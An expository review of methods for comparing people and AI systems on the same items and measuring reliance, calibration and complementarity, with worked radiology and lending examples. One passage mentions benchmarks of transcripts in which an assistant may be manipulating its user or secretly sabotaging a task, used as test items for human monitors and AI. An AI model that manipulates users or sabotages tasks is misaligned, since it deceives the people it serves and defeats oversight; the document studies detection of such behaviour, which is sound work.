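# Modelling human skill and reliance in joint human-AI decision-making

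## The decision problem and what has to be measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person and an AI system judge the same case, and the person usually makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray alongside a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default before deciding whether to approve a loan. Psychologists, economists, physicians and computer scientists study how good these decisions are. Their quality depends on how accurate the person and the AI are separately, whether they make mistakes on the same cases, and how well the person can tell when to follow the AI.

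*High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, a 2023 article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a typical case. A 71-year-old man had a chest X-ray during a health check. A chest radiologist with 16 years of experience read it without help and called it normal. In a second session, the radiologist read it again with the output of an AI system, which marked a possible cancer, and changed the reading to cancer. A CT scan showed a mass 6.8 cm across, and pathology confirmed the cancer.

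Everything that needs measuring is already in this case. There is an item (the X-ray) with a right answer, the person's own answer, the AI's answer, and a final decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set the problem up formally in the same way. Over a set of items, three accuracies follow:

- Unaided accuracy, $A_H$: the share of items the person gets right with no AI help.
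- AI-alone accuracy, $A_{AI}$: the share the AI's answer gets right.
- Joint accuracy, $A_J$: the share on which the final decision is right when both contribute.

All three require someone to know the right answer, so they describe performance on past or test cases. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, a radiologist cannot use them to decide whether to follow the AI on the next patient. They also count every mistake equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. For this reason, medical studies often split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of real findings a reader catches, and specificity, the share of clear cases the reader calls clear.

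### Beating the person and beating both

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each label the same 100 X-rays "cancer" or "no cancer". The counts below are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Radiologist wrong | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The radiologist's unaided accuracy is 70% and the AI's accuracy alone is 85%. She then sees the AI's answers and may change her own. She has no reason to change her answer where the two agree, so 62 decisions stay right and 7 stay wrong. They disagree on the other 31. She switches to the AI's answer on 14 of the 23 cases where the AI is right, and keeps her own on 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. Joint accuracy is (62 + 14 + 6)/100 = 82%.

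The radiologist does 12 points better with the AI than without it, so this is augmentation, which means $A_J > A_H$. It is not complementarity, which requires $A_J > \max(A_H, A_{AI})$, because the AI alone would have scored 3 points higher than the radiologist with the AI.

Real studies show the same pattern. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then revise their answers after seeing those of an AI system with its cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but this was still below the AI's own accuracy, which the published counts imply was 87.5% (644 of 736 decisions).

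Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat augmentation as the minimum to expect. They argue that many studies achieve it mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people, who would have improved by always following it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) similarly criticises earlier experiments in which the AI explained its suggestions, because the explanations raised the team's accuracy only where the AI alone was more accurate than the team.

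The right standard depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a physician to sign every diagnosis, using the AI alone is not an option, so augmentation is the right test. If full automation is an option, accuracy is a reason to keep the person involved only if the pair achieves complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers still struggle to achieve it. Complementarity is also purely relative, so a person with 40% accuracy and an AI with 45% meet the standard if they reach 50% together, even though they are still wrong half the time.

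### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Reliance is the person's tendency to adopt the AI's answer. Over-reliance is adopting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The radiologist in the example over-relied on 2 of the 8 X-rays where over-reliance was possible (25%) and under-relied on 9 of the 23 where under-reliance was possible (39%).

Those percentages count only the X-rays on which she and the AI disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final decision. Under that scheme, the 7 X-rays that both got wrong also count as over-reliance, although the radiologist didn't change her answer to follow the AI. Her over-reliance becomes 9 of 15 (60%) and her under-reliance 9 of 85 (11%). These figures make her seem too deferential,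 when her larger problem was ignoring good advice. Counting only disagreements seems clearly better wherever the person's own first answer is on record.

The physicians in the dermatology study had a similar problem. They adopted the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong. These rates are almost equal, at about 64% and 65%. But the AI was right far more often when they disagreed, so under-reliance led to 61 wrong answers and over-reliance to 17.

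Under-reliance can be severe. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on abdominal X-rays of children, looking for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The AI's sensitivity was 81.7%, while the radiologists' sensitivity was 49.7% alone and 47.6% with the AI's help. So in at least a third of the cases where the child had the condition, the AI correctly flagged the image and the radiologist still called it clear. The AI did have some influence, since the radiologists' specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0% with its help, though one radiologist accounted for much of that gain.

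None of these figures required asking anyone whether they trusted the AI. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that trust and reliance should be kept separate. (XAI is explainable AI, the study of systems that show reasons for their output.) They use Lee and See's standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Measuring that attitude calls for a questionnaire, while an observer can count how often people rely on the AI.

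Mixing up trust and reliance causes confusion. Scharowski and colleagues describe one experiment that measured trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and another that used a survey scale. The first found that explanations raised trust and the second found no effect, but they had measured different things. Attitude and behaviour can also differ within a single study. In a 2003 experiment they cite, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether someone follows advice, so a trust score is at best an indirect guide to what the person will do.

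Ordinary work also produces records of behaviour. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. That is a large rise in reliance, but judging whether it was a good one also requires knowing which flags were correct.

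### When the advice appears

With sequential advice, the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. With concurrent advice, the AI's answer appears together with the question. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* guidance (2022) makes the same distinction for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. A "second reader" displays its marks only after the clinician has finished an unaided reading, while a concurrent reader's marks are available throughout. Other variants include advice that people must request and advice that arrives after a delay.

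The timing of the advice determines what an experimenter can observe. Sequential advice yields the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision for every item, which is enough to fill in the table above and count each change of mind. With concurrent advice, the experimenter sees only the AI's answer and the final decision, and if they match, can't tell whether the person adopted the AI's answer or already agreed with it. This is probably why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used sequential advice and only 4 used concurrent advice (some used both).

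One way around the problem is to have the same people read the same items in a separate session without the AI. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, so that readers do not remember the cases. This gives an unaided answer for each item, but people do not always answer the same way twice, so some apparent changes of mind will be noise.

A drawback of sequential advice is that committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. Steyvers and Kumar cite one study in which sequential advice made decisions more accurate and others that found no overall difference. If the software will show its advice immediately in daily use, a sequential experiment measures a somewhat different activity.

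### Skill, confidence and calibration

A person's skill is how likely they are to answer correctly without help, given how hard the item is. Their confidence is the probability they attach to their own answer being right. Their calibration is how closely that confidence matches their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give at 80% confidence.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, uses simple measures of skill and miscalibration, with data from 227 radiologists who gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. A radiologist who puts the chance of a fracture at 30% counts as answering "no fracture" with 70% confidence. Skill is average accuracy without the AI, and miscalibration is the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. This measure of miscalibration is coarse because overconfidence on some items can cancel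 underconfidence on others.

Even so, the calibration gap provides information that accuracy does not. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those with a smaller gap improved more when they had the AI's predictions. Each standard deviation of calibration was associated with a difference of about half a percentage point, which is small in absolute terms but similar to the AI's average benefit in these data (from 90.1% to 90.6%). A plausible reason is that people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to rely on the AI. However, Martin's analysis shows only an association and cannot establish that better calibration would cause better use of advice.

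### Why average accuracies are not enough

In the earlier example, the radiologist's 70% accuracy and the AI's 85% are consistent with very different tables. If the radiologist also gets wrong every X-ray the AI gets wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can beat 85%. If they never err on the same X-ray, a perfect chooser would score 100%. Telling these cases apart requires comparing their answers item by item, because the averages are the same in both.

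Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared one emergency physician with a commercial AI system on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, using CT scans to establish the right answers. The AI caught 73% of the real findings and the physician caught 62%. Given only those two figures, the share caught by at least one of them could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, and it was actually 90%. But reporting a finding whenever either reader sees it also combines their false alarms, and specificity fell from 97% for the AI alone to 90%. The physician had not seen the AI's output, so these combined results come from two separate sets of answers and do not show what the physician would have done with the AI's help.

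Theoretical work supports this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives two thresholds for AI capability, one for helping the person and one for replacing them. Complementarity is possible only if the threshold for helping is lower, and greater overlap between person and AI narrows the gap between the two. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also concludes that accuracy alone does not guarantee complementarity and that the correlation between human and AI errors matters. In its tests on forecasting questions, current models did not naturally have the error pattern that complementarity requires.

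Even when the overlap is known, joint accuracy depends on when the person follows the AI. In the table of 100 X-rays, a radiologist who always followed the AI would score 85%, and one who never did would score 70%. If she adopted the AI's answer on 20 of the 23 X-rays where only the AI was right, and kept her own on 6 of the 8 where only she was right, she would score 88% and achieve complementarity with the same skill and the same AI. People often fall short of this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, summarises a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected that the AI's evidence partly duplicated their own.

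Steyvers and Kumar separate two reasons why complementarity fails. Either the person's and the AI's answers never contained enough information for a gain, or they did and the person used the AI's advice badly. In the first case, presenting the advice better will not help, and the pair needs a different AI or a different person. In the second, better presentation might help, or a fixed rule could make the choice instead of the person, although such rules do not always help much. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people and AI were about equally accurate and made different errors, but the combining rules they tested still added little over the better of the two.

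The work therefore starts with the person and the AI answering the same items separately, because the paired answers show how much, if anything, the pair could gain. The second step is to estimate the person's skill and uncertainty, which allows predictions for items the person has not yet seen. The third is to measure reliance directly, model how it depends on skill and confidence, and check whether people give the advice the weight it deserves. All three steps are needed before there is a sound basis for choosing a rule to combine the judgements or designing the AI's help around the person. The last step is to test the resulting arrangement on new items against the person alone and the AI alone.

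## Comparing people and AI on the same items

To compare a person and an AI fairly, a researcher gives both the same items, scores both against the same answers, and records the results for each item. The researcher has to decide which people to test, what each side may see and use, where the right answers come from, and which items to include. Any of these decisions can move the result by several points, and some can change which side scores higher.

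*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 420 crowd workers on questions from eight existing test sets. The questions covered long reading passages, graduate-level science, fact-finding on the web, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On the 952 questions held back for testing, individual people were right 43.5% of the time, the majority answer of three people 49.9%, and GPT-5-mini 68.9%.

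### Which people, and how many of them

Taking a majority vote of three people added 6.4 points overall, but the effect differed a lot between test sets.

| Test set | One person | Majority of three | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web fact-finding) | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Hidden Agenda (is the assistant manipulating the user?) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
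| SHADE-Arena (is the assistant secretly sabotaging the task?) | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All eight sets | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

On Hidden Agenda, the AI beat one person but lost to a majority vote of three by only one question out of 60. On SHADE-Arena, voting slightly lowered people's accuracy. If three people answer a yes/no question independently and each is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. This gives 65% at $p = 0.6$ but 41% at $p = 0.44$. Accuracy falls in the second case because voting reinforces a mistake that most people make.

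The AI's answer in this study was the most common of 20 attempts, so comparing it with one person's answer sets a pooled result against a single attempt. It makes sense to test whoever or whatever will make the decision in practice. For example, if one radiologist signs each report, the relevant figure is individual accuracy.

The expertise of the people tested matters at least as much as their number. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Among Readers* (2025) tested six groups of readers with different levels of experience on 125 chest X-rays, looking for air trapped around the lung. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a reader rates a random X-ray with the condition as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.965 and the groups ranged from 0.607 to 0.908. The AI was significantly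 better than five of the groups, but its lead over the strongest group was not statistically significant. A study that recruited only the weakest group would have found a much larger lead for the AI than one that recruited only the strongest.

Which people to test depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a comparison between AI and people in general but would be of little use to a hospital. For decision support, researchers should test the people who would do the work, with their usual spread of skill. The best experts are also worth testing, to check whether anyone still contributes anything the AI lacks. But researchers should choose these experts by their record on other items, since the top scorer among 30 people on any one test was probably also lucky.

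Published comparisons have set the human benchmark both too low and too high. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes an experiment that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with replies that physicians had posted on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, and 22% of the physicians'. Reddit replies are a poor guide to what a physician would write for a patient in a clinic. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes the opposite mistake, in which critics score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Testing actual people guards against this second mistake, but only if they represent the group being compared with the AI.

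### What each side may see and use

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions matter by giving people 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks (published sets of test questions), under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. People scored 66.9% when they glimpsed the image before learning the question, and 81.0% when they knew the question first and could take their time. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the lower score and 6 beat the higher one.

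The answer format affects scores even more. Kang and colleagues had reduced every question to two options. When they restored the original options (up to five) on four of the benchmarks, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. So a model's score on the full question can't meaningfully be compared with a person's score on the shortened one. The order of the options also needs care. In the graduate science questions that Xu and colleagues used, the right answer was always the first option. They doubt that this affected their results, but shuffling the options would have ruled it out.

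Tools are harder to equalise. Xu and colleagues let people search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely entirely on AI, and disabled copying and pasting. This is realistic, but their human scores do not quite measure unaided accuracy. They also paid £15 an hour and encouraged people to finish each question within ten minutes, which is not long for a graduate science problem. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired, whereas researchers can run an algorithm through any number of trials without its performance dropping. Short sessions and a random order of items keep fatigue from affecting the same items for everyone.

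Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), explains why these details affect what a gap means. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys as if they had never heard of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they know. In the same way, a person and a machine with similar abilities can get different scores because they face different constraints. Firestone suggests three ways to deal with this, each with an example from image recognition:

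- Put human limits on the machine. Tiny changes to an image can make a vision system call a cat a dog, while people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that still worked after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. The resulting images looked doglike to people too, at least at a brief glance.
- Put machine limits on the person. Some vision systems label patterns of noise as "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance.
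- Fit the task to each side. People's accuracy on cropped images collapses below a certain crop size, while machines' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually. But the crops came from experiments on people. Funke and colleagues let the machine's own results determine the crops, and its accuracy then collapsed as well.

A gap that remains after this treatment is stronger evidence of a real difference. In Firestone's example, nine image-recognition networks performed barely above chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither human eyesight nor the list of answers could explain that failure. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) adds that researchers' human point of view can bias how they interpret such results.

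Firestone's argument applies to joint decision-making with a qualification. Someone choosing who should read tomorrow's X-rays needs to know how well the radiologist and the AI each perform under tomorrow's conditions, so if the radiologist will have two minutes per image, the test should allow two minutes. Competence matters when the conditions could change. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, people in Kang and colleagues' experiment scored at most 60.6%, while the benchmark's own report gives 98.95% for people. The items and answer formats differed somewhat, but the gap probably arose largely because Kang's participants saw a fixed screen and couldn't zoom. A manager who saw only the lower figure might replace people instead of giving them a way to zoom.

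Readers can judge these comparisons only if researchers report how they made them, and most do not. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit. By default, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them look at the image for as long as they like, and using the same items, options and scoring for people and AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, researchers should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, researchers should explain why and give another reference point, with a reason to think it is useful.

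### Where the right answers come from

*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Collab-CXR, the dataset behind the radiology results of Agarwal and of Martin. Its 227 radiologists read cases from a pool of 324, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the image, so the fairest test of image reading is to compare it with radiologists who also had only the image. Comparing it with radiologists who had the history is closer to practice.

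The researchers used three designs, because each handles repeated reading differently.

| Design | Radiologists | Cases per radiologist | Readings with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60, each read once | On different cases |
| 2 | 33 | 60, each read four times, at least two weeks apart | On the same cases, in random order |
| 3 | 35 | 50, each read twice | On the same cases, always without AI first |

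Design 1 rules out memory of the case, but it compares different X-rays, so it needs many readings to average out differences in their difficulty. Design 3 compares the same X-rays but mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look. Design 2 avoids both problems if two weeks is long enough to forget. It seems to have been, since radiologists' answers did not drift towards AI predictions they had seen in an earlier session. The researchers also offered a random subset of radiologists in designs 1 and 3 money for accuracy, which made no significant difference, though crowd workers on a tedious task might respond differently.

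Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive diagnosis, so Moehring and colleagues had five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, read all 324 cases. Martin averaged their probabilities for each finding and counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%. He counted a radiologist in the experiment as right if their own probability was on the same side of 50% as the average.

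Under this rule, the reference answer can contradict most of the panel. Suppose the five experts put the chance of a fracture at 90%, 90%, 40%, 40% and 30%. The mean is 58%, so the reference answer is "fracture", although three of the five thought it unlikely. The median is 40%, which gives "no fracture". Martin repeated the analysis with the median and found that the association between calibration and improvement with the AI shrank from 0.49 to 0.41 percentage points. With a reference built from other radiologists in the experiment, it rose to 0.67. The direction of the association was the same each time, but its size depended on how the reference was built.

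The reference made from other participants' readings is useful where there is no money for a panel. It must leave out the radiologist being assessed, whose own readings would otherwise help set the answers they are scored against, and it must use only readings made without the AI. If the people who set the answers had seen the AI's output, every case in which they followed it would count as a success for the AI.

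Scoring against an expert panel also limits what the comparison can show. The score measures agreement with five specialists, so an AI that spots a fracture all five missed is marked wrong. An AI trained on radiologists' reports may also gain credit for sharing the panel's mistakes. The panel members cannot serve as the "best experts" in the comparison, because their own answers determine the key and they would score close to perfect. Errors in the answer key matter most when people and AI both do well. Shi and colleagues accepted only test sets with labels at least 90% accurate, but on a yes/no test with 10% of its labels wrong, a person or AI that answers every item correctly scores only 90%.

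### When the outcome is known only for some cases

Sometimes the right answer eventually becomes known, but only for cases that someone chose to act on. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. Suppose a loan officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, and 54 of the 60 repay. If an AI would have refused 8 of the 60, the lender can check whether those 8 repaid, but if it would have approved 15 of the other 40, nobody can check whether they would have repaid.

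An evaluation can overrate the AI if it fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar files. The officer may have refused some of them because of something that is not in the file, such as an evasive answer in the interview, and the assumed repayment rate is then too high.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges with an algorithm on pretrial release decisions, where only released defendants can miss their court date. Their approach relies on courts assigning similar cases to judges of different strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 14 miss court. An algorithm then chooses to detain the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90. If 8 of those 10 missed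 court, the algorithm would have released 80 people with 10 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 14. Every outcome in this calculation is on record because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants. The method cannot assess decisions about defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, and it fails if the judges see different kinds of cases.

Medicine has the same problem when the reference is a test that a physician has to order. Damar and Yaman's comparison used CT scans as the reference, so it could include only patients who had a CT. If physicians order scans mostly for patients they are worried about, accuracy on those patients may differ from accuracy on everyone who has an X-ray. The cleanest solution is to give the reference test to a random sample of all patients, where cost and safety allow it.

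### Which items

The best items are a random sample of the cases that the person and the AI will face. Researchers often choose items differently for good reasons, but this changes what the comparison means.

Test sets often contain a larger share of rare cases than occurs in practice. Suppose a radiologist catches 60% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients, while an AI gets 85% of both groups right. At these rates, the AI is more accurate on a test set where 42% of patients have cancer (85% to 80%), but the radiologist is more accurate in a clinic where 5% have it (93% to 85%). Researchers can correct for this by reporting results separately for patients with and without the disease, then weighting them by how common the disease is in practice.

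Selecting items by how well the AI does on them is a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues chose their test sets partly because there was evidence that AI far outperforms laypeople on them, so the 19-point gap between the AI and the majority vote is partly a product of the selection. Shi and colleagues did roughly the reverse, keeping only test sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because they wanted to study combined judgements and a nearly perfect AI leaves little to improve. They found people and the AI nearly tied, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but that result applies to tasks chosen for being hard for AI.

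Screening individual questions is worse than screening whole test sets. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 equally hard questions correctly, and a person has a 70% chance. If the AI gets 200 wrong and a researcher keeps only those, the AI scores 0% on its original answers and the person scores about 70%. If the AI answers the 200 questions again, it scores about 80%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the AI's true accuracy on the selected questions would usually be between 0% and 80%, but its original answers always understate it. A researcher who needs hard questions should at least collect new answers after choosing them.

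Selection can strongly affect the gap. Xu and colleagues also picked out the questions on which the AI was least confident. On 122 of these, its accuracy dropped to 37.7% and the human majority's to 35.2%, narrowing the gap from 19 points to 2.5. In practice, a system can observe the AI's confidence and send such questions to people, but the small gap applies only to that group.

### The disagreements carry the information

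Once a person and an AI have answered the same items, we can test whether the gap between their scores could be due to chance. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the radiologist scored 70% and the AI 85%. Both were right on 62 and both were wrong on 7, so the whole gap comes from the other 31. The AI alone was right on 23 of these, and the radiologist alone on 8.

Let $b$ be the number of items that only the AI got right, $c$ the number that only the person got right, and $n$ the total. The gap in accuracy and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) are

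$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ = 15 points and $SE$ = 5.4 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 to 25.5 points. McNemar's test directly checks whether the two are equally good. If they were, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would occur about 1 time in 100.

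The interval also depends on how far their errors overlap, as three ways of getting 70% and 85% on 100 X-rays show.

| How their errors overlap | Only AI right | Only radiologist right | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same X-ray | 30 | 15 | 2 to 28 points |
| The example above | 23 | 8 | 4.5 to 25.5 points |
| The radiologist also misses every X-ray the AI misses | 15 | 0 | 8 to 22 points |

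The gap is 15 points in every row, but the evidence is much stronger in the last row because every disagreement favours the same side. The table of joint results needs only four numbers, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### People are a sample too

The interval above covers only how this radiologist would compare with this AI on more X-rays of the same kind, not how other radiologists would. Damar and Yaman tested 920 patients but only one physician, so their figures are fairly precise for that physician and almost uninformative about physicians in general.

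Suppose $P$ people each answer the same $I$ items. The uncertainty in their average accuracy has three sources: people differ in ability, items differ in difficulty, and individual answers vary for other reasons. If $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_E$ are the sizes of these variations, then

$$SE^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{P \times I}.$$

Adding items does not shrink the first term. Suppose $\sigma_P$ is 8 points, $\sigma_I$ is 30 points, $\sigma_E$ is 34 points, and the budget covers 3,000 readings.

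| People | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 300 | 3.1 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3.4 points |

Treating all 3,000 readings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.8 points in every row, which is far too small. The same formula applies when estimating the gap with the AI, except that the item term depends on how much the gap varies from item to item.

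Researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person and each item its own random adjustment. Xu and colleagues fitted one to individual answers, with a further adjustment for each test set. Martin used a simpler method, computing standard errors that allow for similarity among readings by the same radiologist. Both methods are far better than ignoring the problem, but neither can make up for having only three readers.

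### A new model needs a new comparison

A comparison applies to one AI model under one set of instructions. Shi and colleagues tested two models on the same 3,957 items. Against Anthropic's Sonnet, only the human committee was right on 12.7% of items and only the model on 15.5%. Against Google's Gemini, the figures were 13.2% and 14.2%. The formula for paired answers puts Sonnet ahead of the committee by 2.8 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 4.5. Gemini's lead is 1 point, with an interval from about −0.6 to 2.6, so it may have no lead at all. (Both intervals are too narrow, because they treat the human raters as fixed.)

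A new model can also match the old one's accuracy while failing on different items. Kang and colleagues found that models that process the image and the question separately tended to miss the same questions as people who had only glimpsed the image. Models that process them together made errors more like those of people who knew the question and took their time. Replacing one kind with the other would change which cases need a person's attention, even if accuracy stayed the same.

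Data from people usually stay useful for longer than data from AI models. If the task and the people have not changed, researchers can keep the human answers and run only the new model on the same items, at little cost. However, items chosen because an old model failed on them no longer fairly test whether AI needs help, since the new model may answer them easily. Public questions may also have been in the new model's training data, a risk that Xu and colleagues acknowledge for GPT-5-mini. Keeping some items private and adding recent cases with each new model helps with both problems.

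## Working out how much a pair could gain

The four-cell table used for the radiologist and her AI also shows how much a pair could gain. Shi and colleagues' published figures give this table for their committees of three people and Anthropic's Sonnet.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

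Opportunity, written $\Omega$, is the share of items on which the person is right and the AI is wrong (12.7% here). Risk, written $R$, is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI is right (15.5%). These names make sense if the AI's answer is the default, because replacing it with the person's answer corrects a mistake on the opportunity items and introduces one on the risk items.

Now imagine a chooser, the oracle, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it. The oracle fails only when both are wrong, so its accuracy is

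$$O = A_{AI} + \Omega = A_H + R.$$

Both sums give 78.0% here. The oracle therefore beats the AI by $\Omega$ and the person by $R$. Its lead over the better of the two is the smaller of these leads:

$$O - \max(A_H, A_{AI}) = \min(\Omega, R).$$

For the committees and Sonnet, that is 12.7 points. In the earlier example of the radiologist and 100 X-rays, opportunity is 8%, risk is 23% and oracle accuracy is 93%, so she and her AI could beat the AI alone by at most 8 points. If an AI is right 95% of the time, nobody can add more than 5 points to its accuracy.

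A real chooser gains one item each time it takes the person's answer on an opportunity item, and loses one each time it does so on a risk item. If it treats every disagreement alike, it always follows the same party and scores what that party scores alone. To do better, it needs a way to tell the 8 X-rays from the 23. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises a related result that Donahue and colleagues (2022) proved. They divided cases into types and assumed that the pair's error rate on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. Complementarity is then impossible if the two error rates are the same for every type, or if one party is at least as good as the other on all of them.

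Ferrario proves that no rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's can beat the oracle, but averaging can when the answers are numerical estimates. If a person values a house at $190,000, an AI values it at $210,000 and it sells for $200,000, the oracle is off by $10,000 and the average is exactly right.

### Why the oracle promises too much

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions and its partner answers by tossing a coin. The coin is right on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, so opportunity is 10% and oracle accuracy is 90%. Oracle accuracy assumes knowledge of which tosses are right, but the tosses contain no information about the answers, so nobody could use them to improve on 80%.

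This happens with real data too. In Attune, one of the test sets Shi and colleagues used, each question is which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. On its 412 questions, Sonnet scored 53.4%, the human committees 46.1% and the oracle 70.4%. The oracle's 17-point lead over Sonnet may overstate how much the pair could gain, because replacing the committees' answers with coin flips would have given an oracle accuracy of about 77%.

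The answers alone were almost useless for improving on Sonnet. When the two disagreed, Sonnet was right 100 times and the committee 70 times, so the best fixed policy was to follow Sonnet. When they agreed, they were right about half the time.

However, the type of question may help predict which side is right. When the two replies were nearly identical, the committees were right in 42 disagreements and Sonnet in 25. On the other questions, Sonnet was right in 75 and the committees in 28. Following the committees only on near-identical pairs would have added 17 right answers, or about 4 points. That is probably optimistic because the pattern was found in the same questions, although a similar split (38 to 25) appeared with Google's Gemini. So perhaps 4 of the apparent 17 points were attainable.

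One remedy is to correct for guessing. Assume that on questions with $k$ options a person either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If they are right on a share $q$ of the items the AI gets wrong, the share they actually knew is

$$\frac{kq - 1}{k - 1}.$$

For the coin, $q = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, so the result is zero. The radiologist was right on 8 of the 15 X-rays that the AI got wrong, so her result is about 0.07, or one of the 15 X-rays. On this reading, she knew the answer for that one, guessed on the other 14 and got 7 of those right, so her opportunity falls from 8% to 1%.

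The correction assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, so it is unreliable on items that mislead people into doing worse than chance. Items that mislead the AI often mislead people too. On the Attune questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right only 36% of the time, and the formula gives a negative number. A person may know the answers to some of these questions and be badly misled on others, and in the formula the questions that mislead them offset the ones they know.

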